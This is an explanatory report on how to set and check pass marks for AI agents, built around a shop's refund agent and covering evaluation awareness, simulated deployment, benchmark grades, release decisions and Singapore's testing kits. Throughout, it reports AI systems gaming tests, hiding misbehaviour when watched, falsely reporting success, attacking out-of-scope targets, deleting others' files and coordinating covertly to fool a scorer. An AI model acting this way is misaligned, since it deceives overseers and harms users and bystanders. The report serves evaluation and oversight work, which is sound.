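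Some experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task on which models often cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work in a single environment.

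Tests can also make agents look worse than they are in real use. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large one. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the purpose was to check whether it respected warnings, and 18% when told that it was to check whether it resisted prompt injection.

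These findings are compatible if a model's behaviour depends on its guess about what the tester is looking for. A model that suspects a test is likely to guess that it should resist when the task is designed to tempt it, but on a task about warnings it may guess wrong and fail where it would have succeeded in real use. If the refund agent takes an odd request for a fraud test, it may be stricter than usual, and the test would then understate wrong refunds and overstate wrongful refusals.

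Agents may also try to find out how they are scored. METR reported in August 2026 that agents did so in an OpenAI evaluation the previous month.

Developers and testers can disagree about why a model behaved well in a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of the test.

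Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. For the shop, a refund to a stranger therefore fails the hard gate even if the agent remarks in its trajectory that the customer is probably fake.

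A limit on evaluation awareness would be a poor pass mark. Forkast reported in July 2026 that the testing organisation Apollo Research had found explicit statements of awareness in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been aware of tests less often, or it may only have stated its awareness less often. A better threshold would limit the difference between test results and results from similar cases in real use.

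### Tests close to real use

One remedy is to build tests that the agent can't distinguish from its normal work. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, strips out identifying details, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write one. It then counts how often the new replies contain some undesired behaviour. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of the tasks in traditional tests.

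OpenAI compared its predicted rates with those it measured after release. It made its predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance, covering 20 types of behaviour, and those for other models in retrospect. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. If the shop's own simulation were this accurate and showed 0.4% wrong refunds, the real rate could easily be 0.6%, above the 0.5% limit. The shop would have to measure 0.33% or less to allow for an error of a factor of 1.5, and half of all errors would be larger than that.

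The method doesn't help with the shop's limit on disclosures, which is four in a million, because OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages (five in a million). It also doesn't replace testing by attackers, because it uses past conversations, which don't include new attacks.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because replaying a conversation would mean repeating its actions. OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools, with access to the original record, the code from that time and a database of earlier tool responses. A discriminator then tried to distinguish simulated runs from real ones. With this extra information, the simulation's realism score rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the discriminator did no better than chance. The shop has an easier job because it can copy its own order system, but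 the copy needs believable customers and order histories. If the database has 20 customers who all joined on the same day, an agent could suspect that it is being tested.

Outside testers are at a disadvantage here because they rarely see private conversations. When OpenAI replayed a public collection of chatbot conversations instead, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. The shop could narrow this gap by giving an independent tester a sample of past requests with the personal details removed.

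### When the agent changes

Even when a test is realistic, its result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. METR based its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot, using observations from 23 September, about seven weeks before the November release. A buyer who relies on such an evaluation needs to know what the developer changed between the evaluation and the release.

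In the competition data, attack success rates differed widely between two versions of the same model. Dziemian and colleagues retried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is probably more secure, but the comparison favours it because the collection includes attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro. Switching on extended reasoning in Kimi K2 lowered the success rate from 35% to 30%.

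New versions can also be worse. OpenAI used 120,000 records of its employees' work with agents based on GPT-5.4 to simulate the same work with GPT-5.5. As a check, it ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation and got rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A new version can also fail in a way that nobody had listed. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The shop can't write a test case for a failure it hasn't thought of, so someone should read a sample of trajectories from each new version.

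The measured rate also depends on the software around the model, including its prompt and safeguards. The line that peralice added to the prompt cut Fable 5.2's cheating by 27 percentage points, and the shop's staff might add a sentence to the agent's instructions without thinking of it as a new version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that they are one model with two levels of safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. A test of Mythos on tasks in those fields would therefore be a poor guide to what Fable will do.

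A change in permissions can make an agent unacceptable even if its score stays the same. Suppose the shop lets the agent pay out larger refunds without approval, and the average wrong refund now costs $80 instead of $40. The agent makes no more mistakes, but the budget of $2,000 a month now covers only 25 wrong refunds, so the highest acceptable error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.25%.

Other agents can change the requests the shop receives even if the shop changes nothing. A customer typing each message might give up after two refusals, but a customer's AI agent can rephrase the request a hundred times in an afternoon, which makes it easier to find a loophole that takes many attempts.

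### Hidden tests and retest triggers

Passing a test is weak evidence if the supplier already knew the requests, so the shop should keep its test requests hidden and replace them regularly. Dziemian and colleagues published the software for their competition but held back most of the attacks, and they plan to run new competitions every quarter. The shop should also keep the scoring program where the agent can't reach it. A monitor for cheating can't replace these precautions because it may miss some cases. AISI treats the cheating its own monitor detects as a lower bound.

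Replacing the test makes scores harder to compare. If the old agent got 98% on the old requests and the new agent gets 96% on the new ones, either the agent got worse or the requests got harder. The shop can find out by running the old agent on the new requests. If the old agent also gets 96%, the requests are probably harder. This only works if the supplier keeps the old version available.

Frequent retesting also produces false alarms. A shop that ran the 598-test plan every week would reject an unchanged agent with a 0.1% failure rate almost every other week. The plan with 5,100 tests and 17 allowed failures avoids this, but it takes as many requests as the shop receives in two weeks.

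The shop could instead wait for its monitoring to show a problem, but that could take weeks. Suppose an update doubles the rate of wrong refunds from 0.25% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of noticing the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the shop would need to grade about 7,400 requests handled by each version. That is more than three weeks of traffic after the update, and staff would have to check every decision.

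It is more practical to decide in advance which changes require a new test, and how much of the test to repeat. The shop's list of retest triggers might look like this:

| Change | What it could affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Everything, including resistance to attacks | The full test and the full attack budget |
| Edited instructions or refund policy | Decisions under the edited rule, and possibly others | New cases for that rule, plus a random sample of the rest |
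| New tool or data source | Ways to disclose data, and places to hide an attack | Conduct tests and attacks that involve the new tool |
| Higher refund limit | The cost of each mistake | The calculation of the threshold, and tests on large refunds |
| Many requests from customers' own agents | The mix of requests and the number of attempts | A new sample of requests, and a larger attack budget |

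The less drastic rows involve some guesswork, because a small edit can have effects far from the rule it was meant to change. The random sample is there to catch these effects, although a small sample will reveal only large ones. The shop also can't respond to a change it doesn't know about, so its contract should require the supplier to keep the model version fixed, give notice before changing it, and record which version handled each request.

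## Pass marks that developers and benchmark makers already use

Before the shop writes its limits into a contract, it may want to know what others accept. Benchmark makers publish grades, and model developers decide before each release whether a model is good enough. Few of these pass marks are numbers fixed and published in advance.

### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate is MLCommons's safety benchmark for chatbots. Testers use prompts that invite harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. A set of evaluator models checks each response against a written standard, and the score is the percentage of responses that violate it. MLCommons gives each chatbot a grade for each category and an overall grade.

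The top grade, Excellent, has a fixed limit, while the other four depend on a reference system. MLCommons builds that system by combining the two models that do best on the benchmark among fairly small ones (fewer than 15 billion parameters) with downloadable weights. The multiples in the second column come from MLCommons, but the last two columns use invented violation rates for the reference system.

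| Grade | Share of violating responses | If the reference violates 2% of the time | If it violates 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1% to 0.25% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% | 0.25% to 0.75% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 3% to 6% | 0.75% to 1.5% |
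| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 6% | Above 1.5% |

A chatbot that violates the standard in 0.8% of its responses gets Very Good against the first reference and Fair against the second. If the reference's violation rate fell to 0.2%, no chatbot could get Very Good, because that grade requires a rate below half the reference's, and any rate below 0.1% is already Excellent.

This makes a relative grade awkward to put in a contract. But it has the advantage that the limits loosen when the prompts get harder, because the reference does worse too, whereas a fixed percentage, like the 95% refusal rate in China's standard for generative AI, stays the same.

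Mistakes by the evaluator models pull the relative grades towards Good. If the evaluators catch every real violation but also flag 2% of the harmless responses, a reference with a true violation rate of 2% scores about 4%, and a chatbot with a true rate of 0.8% scores about 2.8%. The chatbot now has 0.7 times the reference's rate instead of 0.4 times, so its grade drops from Very Good to Good. The same mistakes would prevent even a chatbot that never violated the standard from being graded Excellent.

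MLCommons's *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines Good as a competitive level of safety given the state of the art. A buyer can therefore use the grade to compare a chatbot with others, but not to judge whether any of them is safe enough. MLCommons warned at the launch that the grades are not an absolute measure of safety, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). The fixed 0.1% threshold is MLCommons's "current ideal goal", which sounds more like an aspiration than a calculation of tolerable harm.

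The first version also tested only single responses to single prompts in English, so its grades, like China's limits, don't cover what an agent does with its tools.

One of MLCommons's reporting rules would suit the shop whatever it thinks of the grades. Anyone who quotes an official grade must give the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system tested, and the date they looked up the result. Without those details, a reader couldn't tell whether the grade was set against an old reference or a new one.

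The other practice is to keep scoring separate from the pass mark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) covers prompts built to get around a model's safety rules, in 11 of the 12 categories. Annotators score each response on two scales, Legitimization and Enablement. Judging by their names, the first concerns whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the second whether it helps someone carry it out. A separate document states which scores count as violations, so MLCommons can revise the scoring rules and the limits independently. The shop's graders could likewise record that the agent overpaid by $15, and the shop could set a separate rule for whether that counts as a failure. If the shop later changes the rule, it can recount its old results without grading them again. It should keep the old rule on file, because a recount also makes it easy to turn a fail into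 a pass.

### MLCommons's work on agents

MLCommons (2025) asked its members almost the same question as the shop's. It asked them to imagine deciding whether to launch an agent that could place an order or issue a refund, and to say which evaluations they would need. It then held a summit on agent reliability with several partners, including the AI Verify Foundation, and 34 organisations attended.

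This work led to the maturity ladder, which has levels instead of grades. A product on a lower level might have been shown to work under normal conditions but not yet to resist attackers. MLCommons (2025) released the ladder as version 0.1 to collect feedback, and plans to choose tasks based on which products are close to being sold.

The ladder therefore gives the shop a sensible order for testing, with ordinary competence before resistance to fraud, but not yet an established grade to demand from suppliers. The order also has a drawback for a refund agent, which faces fraudsters from its first day. A product that has passed only the lower levels isn't ready to handle money without other protection.

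### Release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers have to decide whether a model is good enough each time they release one. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The problem lay in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

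There is no sign that OpenAI had published a numerical pass mark for those tests. For each model it deploys, the company does publish a system card, a long report on safety testing that shows what kinds of test it runs. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the shelved model's predecessor, includes alignment tests of whether the model respects warnings, whether it leaves bait alone while working on hard hacking problems, and whether it deceives the user when its search tool is broken.

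OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts many of its dangerous-capability tests by the capability threshold they help to assess, High or Critical. A low score on these tests wouldn't make a deceptive model acceptable. In the GPT-6 Astra card, by contrast, the headings for the alignment tests name a behaviour but no level. GPT-6.1 Astra was never deployed, so outsiders can't compare its results with those of the models before and after it.

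Tests by outsiders fill some of the gap. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests AISI ran before the model's release. AISI asked the model only to complete a security evaluation in a fully simulated setting, and switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks. The model attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

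A comparative threshold that barred any new model from doing worse than the last one on any test would have blocked the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released it, so either the company had no such rule for the model alone or it trusted the classifiers to compensate for the worse results. Either position would be reasonable, but outsiders can't tell which one OpenAI took without a published rule.

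Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. In one set of tests, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

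The fall from 39% is large enough to matter. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced beforehand what rate would count as low, so readers can't tell whether 6% would have earned the same rating as 3.1%. The rating presumably rests on much more than this one test, which makes it a better judgement but harder for outsiders to check. The model's tendency to treat situations as possible tests adds further doubt.

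Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't make all its safety evidence public, because some could help malicious people and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore begun to give a team from METR access like that of its own employees, and METR will publish its assessments of the risk. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include expertise and independence, which rules out anyone who holds shares in the company they evaluate.

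Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether this arrangement will provide meaningful oversight. METR's team may well be able to confirm that the 3.1% is correct and that the tests were sensible. To judge whether the model passed, they would also need a standard, and if the company's only standard is "low", the evaluators have to set their own.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing developers is premature, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. She argues that safety standards can't develop while the evidence consists of opaque judgement.

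### Cheating rates and three possible limits

One set of public results can be used to try out some pass marks. In December 2026 Gray Swan, which ran the prompt injection competition, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to report results from its own safety tests. One of these is a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

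*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes test scenarios in 11 environments. The testers repeat each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, the testers asked an agent to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't file a report.

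| Model | Cheating rate | Limit of 1% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
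| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These verdicts use the lenient decision rule, which is based only on the measured rate. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it clearly fails at 1%, but a buyer who wanted evidence that the true rate was below 5% would have to fail it at 5% too. At 1%, one of the two OpenAI models passes and the other fails, although their measured rates differ by only 0.3 percentage points. If the measured rates were the true rates, a tester would need about 16,000 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

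The average can also hide frequent cheating in the scenario that matters most to a buyer. An agent that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4% and pass at 5%. If that one scenario resembled refund work, the agent would be useless to the shop. Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so a buyer can check for this. The company keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders have to trust it about their quality. It pays for these public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

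The gap between 4.1% and 8.0% reflects the models on sale in December 2026, not the harm that cheating does, so it is a poor reason to set the limit at 5%. To set its own limit, the shop needs to know how often its agent would have the opportunity to cheat and how much harm each case would do.

Suppose that 50 of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests offer such an opportunity, perhaps because closing a ticket early would make the agent's figures look better, and that the tracker's rates apply to them. If each instance of cheating costs the shop $40, even Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost it about $1,260 a month, within its $2,000 budget. If each instance discloses a customer's data and costs $50,000, GPT-6.2 Astra would cost an average of $20,000 a month, ten times the budget. The shop could accept any cheating rate in the first situation but at most 0.08% in the second, so none of the three limits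 in the table is right for either.

The tracker's rates might not apply elsewhere. In the one environment peralice tried, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, against 4.1% on the tracker. Definitions of cheating also differ. AISI counts an agent as cheating if it leaves the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. This is close to Gray Swan's third type of cheating, but it doesn't obviously cover an agent that defeats the purpose of a goal within the rules. A 5% limit on one of these tests is therefore a different requirement from a 5% limit on the other.

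Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of sessions. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. As a group, these agents would have failed a 1% limit on either behaviour, yet people were using them for daily work. The users may have found the 2% rate tolerable or may not have noticed it.

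A model's rank also depends on which property is tested. Google's newest models did worse on cheating than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection. A shop worried about hidden instructions in customers' emails might reasonably prefer a model that resists them but exceeds the 5% limit on cheating, if the shop's own payment tool prevents the kinds of cheating that matter.

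### Whether to publish the mark in advance

Developers have some good reasons to keep their pass marks unpublished or flexible, and the usual one is to prevent gaming. A team that knows the limit is 3% can train the model on similar tasks until it scores 2.9%, even if its behaviour doesn't improve elsewhere. Cotra thinks it is hard to tell whether training has already taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

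That is a good argument for hiding the test but a much weaker one for hiding the pass mark. Schools announce that 60% is a pass without handing out the questions. And a developer's own staff are best placed to game its internal tests, and they know the mark anyway.

A stronger reason to let developers revise their pass marks is that agents can misbehave in new ways. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, where they looked for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer. Pass marks written in June would probably not have covered message boards, so a developer strictly bound to them could have approved a model that behaved this way. By September, the GPT-6 Astra card had a section on unintended communication between agents.

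Developers also have to judge how severe a failure is, and a percentage can't replace that judgement. Deleting another team's file may be worse than tampering with a scorer in ten runs, depending on what was in the file. They will keep meeting cases that don't fit the severity classes they wrote down.

Novelty and severity justify a developer in applying a stricter standard than its published pass mark, but not a laxer one, which is what commercial pressure favors. In September, OpenAI gave up a planned release because of an unpublished standard, which shows that such standards can have force. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan's results suggest that the new model cheats very little, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change in verdict came from a better model and how much, if any, from a lower standard.

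A published minimum would deal with most of this. The developer would state the metric, test conditions, limit and decision rule before testing, and could still withhold a model that passed. If it released a model that failed, it would have to explain why in public. A developer that still feared gaming could give the limit privately to an evaluator such as METR before testing, and the evaluator could later confirm whether the developer had kept to it.

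California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the capability thresholds they use, but it doesn't set those thresholds. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the act to matter well beyond the state. Because the act is about catastrophic risks, the shop won't learn from these disclosures what error rate its supplier considered acceptable for refunds. It has to ask for that figure, and when the supplier set it, before signing.

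## Singapore's starter kits for testing LLM applications and agents

If the supplier gives the shop an error rate, the shop still has to judge whether the tests behind it were any good. IMDA's two voluntary starter kits, one for LLM applications and one for agents, offer guidance on judging such tests. The first lets each organisation set its own pass mark, and it is unclear whether the second specifies one.

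### From a pilot to two kits

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began by testing real applications instead of models alone. IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) describes their Global AI Assurance Pilot, which brought together testing companies and businesses that use generative AI. The pilot involved over 30 companies and covered 17 applications, including a chatbot that answers travellers' questions at Changi Airport. The testing company Prism Eval attacked this chatbot with a program that kept rewriting its prompts based on how misleading or unsafe the chatbot's replies were.

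AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) reports that the participants wanted industry standards on what to test and how, a way to accredit testing, and more automation. IMDA published a draft starter kit in May 2025 as a first response. The agency gave the public four weeks to comment and promised software for running the tests, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's article *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy*. The software is Project Moonshot, the foundation's open-source testing toolkit.

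AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the four risks the draft covered: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Version 1.0, published in January 2026, also covers bias in decision making.

In the same month, IMDA published its governance framework for agents. It advises organisations to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and to check regularly that this oversight still works. It also recommends testing agents before deployment for execution accuracy, policy adherence and tool use. The shop would check that the customer gets the right refund, that the agent follows the refund policy, and that it calls the payment tool correctly. The framework describes what to test but is not a testing manual. When it launched, Marketing-Interactive reported that IMDA was developing separate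 testing guidelines for agents.

IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026) describes more than ten case studies and new advice on systems of several agents, agents run by third parties, and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily). Automation bias matters to a shop that releases its agent in stages because, if staff approve the agent's proposals without reading them, a month without a rejection is no evidence that the proposals were right.

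Meanwhile, the pilot had continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. In July 2025, AI Verify Foundation (2025) listed agents among the new areas it wanted sandbox tests to cover. By May 2026, the programme had tested 30 applications, including agents, in 14 sectors, according to The Edge Singapore. IMDA drew on this work for the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, which it launched on 14 October 2026. An international successor to the first kit, the proposed standard ISO/IEC 42119-8, is also in preparation, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

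### How version 1.0 works

Version 1.0 is for applications that use a language model to produce text, for example to answer questions or summarise documents. IMDA expects an organisation to test the finished application, with its safeguards in place, before release. The process has three steps: identify the risks and set thresholds, run the tests, and assess the results.

The table gives the five risks, with examples from the shop added.

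| Risk | What the tests of the whole application measure | Parts to examine | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Accuracy on its own subject, and how it handles questions outside it | Document retrieval | Tells a customer that the return period is 60 days instead of 30 |
| Bias in decision making | Differences between groups, and whether a decision changes when one attribute changes | Model, instructions, input filters | Refuses more claims from one district |
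| Undesirable content | What harmful content it produces, how easily, and whether it refuses too much | Filters, instructions | Insults an angry customer |
| Data leakage | What sensitive data it reveals, how easily, and whether it refuses too much | Filters, instructions | Emails one customer another's address |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Resistance to direct attacks and to instructions hidden in documents | Filters, instructions | Obeys a command hidden in an attached receipt |

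Not every risk matters to every application, so IMDA suggests identifying the relevant ones by starting either from a full list of risks or from what matters most to the organisation and the people it affects. CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions, took the second approach. It prioritised the risk of inaccurate figures but also planned for people who might prompt the software into reporting zero emissions.

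IMDA says organisations generally treat a risk as material if a bad output could harm their reputation or cause legal trouble. Using that test, the shop could overlook wrongful refusals, because a customer who loses $40 may never sue or complain in public. IMDA's other criteria help because they include who is affected and how badly. They also include volume. Even if staff review the agent's work, they may not be able to check 10,000 requests a month carefully.

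The second step starts with output testing, which checks what the application produces without examining how it works internally. For long answers, IMDA suggests splitting the text into claims and calculating two scores. Precision is the share of the application's claims that are accurate. Completeness is the number of accurate claims divided by the number that a full answer should contain.

IMDA gives the example of a message about a headphone refund that makes five claims: the customer can get a refund, must return the headphones within 14 days, must pay for shipping, will get the full price back, and will have the money within five to seven business days. Suppose the shop's agent makes four claims in its reply and gets three right. Its precision is 75% (three of four) and its completeness is 60% (three of five). IMDA suggests that a question-answering application might put precision first,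 since users can always ask for more. That is less convincing for refunds, because a customer who doesn't know about the shipping cost has no reason to ask about it. The shop should set a threshold for each score.

Checking for bias requires two kinds of test because a difference between groups can have a cause other than bias. If the agent approves 90% of requests from one district and 84% from another, the districts may be sending different kinds of requests. A perturbation test rules out that explanation by changing only the address in a request. The shop should run each version several times, since an agent can change its decision by chance.

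Component testing checks the individual parts of the application. It helps to find the cause of a failure, and it can also reveal a fault behind a correct answer. For example, an agent might retrieve last year's refund policy but still answer correctly because the 30-day rule hasn't changed.

Testers can examine a component by itself or compare the application with and without it. If an agent leaks data in 10 of 2,000 test runs without its output filter and in 2 of 2,000 with it, the filter appears to stop about four in five leaks. IMDA adds that an agent's output filter may also check tool calls before they take effect. This is one of the few places where version 1.0 deals with actions.

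IMDA recommends benchmarks for risks that testers can foresee and red teaming for the rest. In red teaming, people or programs probe a system for weaknesses. IMDA also lists ready-made "core benchmarks". AILuminate was already available in Moonshot when version 1.0 came out, but IMDA was still developing its benchmarks on Singapore's law and on facts about Southeast Asia. IMDA lists no core benchmarks for bias or data leakage, because both depend too much on the application. The shop would have to write nearly all its own tests.

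An organisation with little money can run the full test once and repeat only a targeted part, such as the prompts that produced borderline answers. This saves work but can miss unstable behaviour. If an agent mishandles a request one time in five, it has an 80% chance of passing a single run, and testers won't repeat the request if the answer looks clearly right.

### Analysing failures and testing again

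The third step is to compare the results with the thresholds and find out what went wrong. IMDA advises breaking scores down by topic, customer group, type of data or method of attack, and checking how much they vary between runs. Testers should also read the failed answers, because two unsafe answers may have different causes, and a very low score sometimes results from grading errors by the language model used to score the answers.

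IMDA describes three occasions for retesting. At scheduled reviews, a small part of the original test is enough. If users report problems that the test didn't cover, the organisation may need to add test cases. After a significant change, such as a new model or new instructions, the organisation should repeat the tests with the same benchmarks to see whether the application has become less safe.

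A small test at a scheduled review can detect only a large decline. Suppose the shop repeats 50 requests and the agent's rate of wrong refunds has risen from 0.5% to 2%. The chance of seeing at least one wrong refund is about 64%, but it would be 22% even if the rate were still 0.5%. One failure therefore doesn't show that the agent has got worse, but the shop should treat it as a reason to run the full test.

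### The guidance on thresholds

IMDA rejects a universal baseline and asks each organisation to set a threshold for every risk scenario it has identified. IMDA describes two main kinds of threshold.

Hard gates are for severe or irreversible harm. For illegal content, such as material that supports terrorism, and for high-stakes topics such as self-harm, IMDA sets the threshold at zero failures on the benchmark. If the application fails on any prompt, the developer has to fix the problem and test again. Thresholds set by regulation are also hard gates.

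By the zero-failure rule, an application that passes 100 prompts about self-harm could still fail on up to about 3% of similar prompts. IMDA also warns that the application may still produce such content in unusual cases. Passing shows only that the developer has dealt with the known failures in the benchmark. The gate is still worth having, because nobody should release an application with a known failure of this kind. For disclosures of customers' data, the shop also needs its limit of four per million and evidence that it meets that limit.

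Where there is no obvious absolute limit, IMDA suggests a comparative threshold. Besides human performance, it offers four bases for comparison, each with a weakness for the refund agent:

- **Similar applications.** The shop could require its agent to do at least as well as the average competitor. The average may be poor, and most public rankings compare models instead of applications.
- **The underlying model.** The application should be at least as safe as the model inside it. This can expose harm from retraining the model or giving it bad instructions, but a model without tools can't send a refund to a stranger.
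- **The previous version.** A new version should be at least as safe as the old one. If the shop dismisses a rise of 0.1 percentage points as noise at each of five updates, wrong refunds can still go from 0.5% to 1%.
- **A quick sample test.** Where the use is new or nothing else is available, the organisation can base its threshold on how the application does on part of the test.

A threshold based on a quick sample is the hardest to defend. If the agent gets 47 of 50 requests right, the shop might set its threshold at 94%, but that figure measures the agent's current performance, not how much harm the shop can tolerate. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 98%. A quick sample is better used to find out whether a test is far too easy or far too hard.

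### Litmus and Moonshot

IMDA's main example of a threshold is the default 95% pass mark of Litmus, a test from GovTech, the government's technology agency. Litmus uses 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate answers in categories such as security, specialised advice and political content. Agencies can adjust the pass mark.

The reasoning for the 95% threshold is that most users are harmless and won't try sophisticated attacks. An application should therefore resist nearly all casual attempts to misuse it and many of the more skilful ones, but no application can withstand every creative attack. This is a good argument for a threshold below 100%, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be 95% instead of 93% or 98%.

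The percentage also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose an application resists 99% of casual attempts and 70% of skilful ones. If 200 of the 1,600 prompts are skilful, the application gives 74 unsafe responses, scores 95.4% and passes. With 400 skilful prompts, it gives 132 and scores 91.8%. An agency that compares this year's score with last year's needs to know whether GovTech has changed the mix.

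In addition to its percentage, Litmus has a separate rule for the most serious failures. If an application gives harmful specialised advice or misleads citizens on something important, even one failure requires investigation and a fix.

Moonshot runs many of the tests that IMDA recommends. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to connect an application and choose a risk to test. Each set of prompts comes with a suitable evaluator. For AILuminate's prompts, Moonshot uses a version of Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, because it misses fewer unacceptable responses than the alternatives the developers considered. Users can choose a different evaluator, so Moonshot scores on the same prompts are comparable only if they come from the same evaluator.

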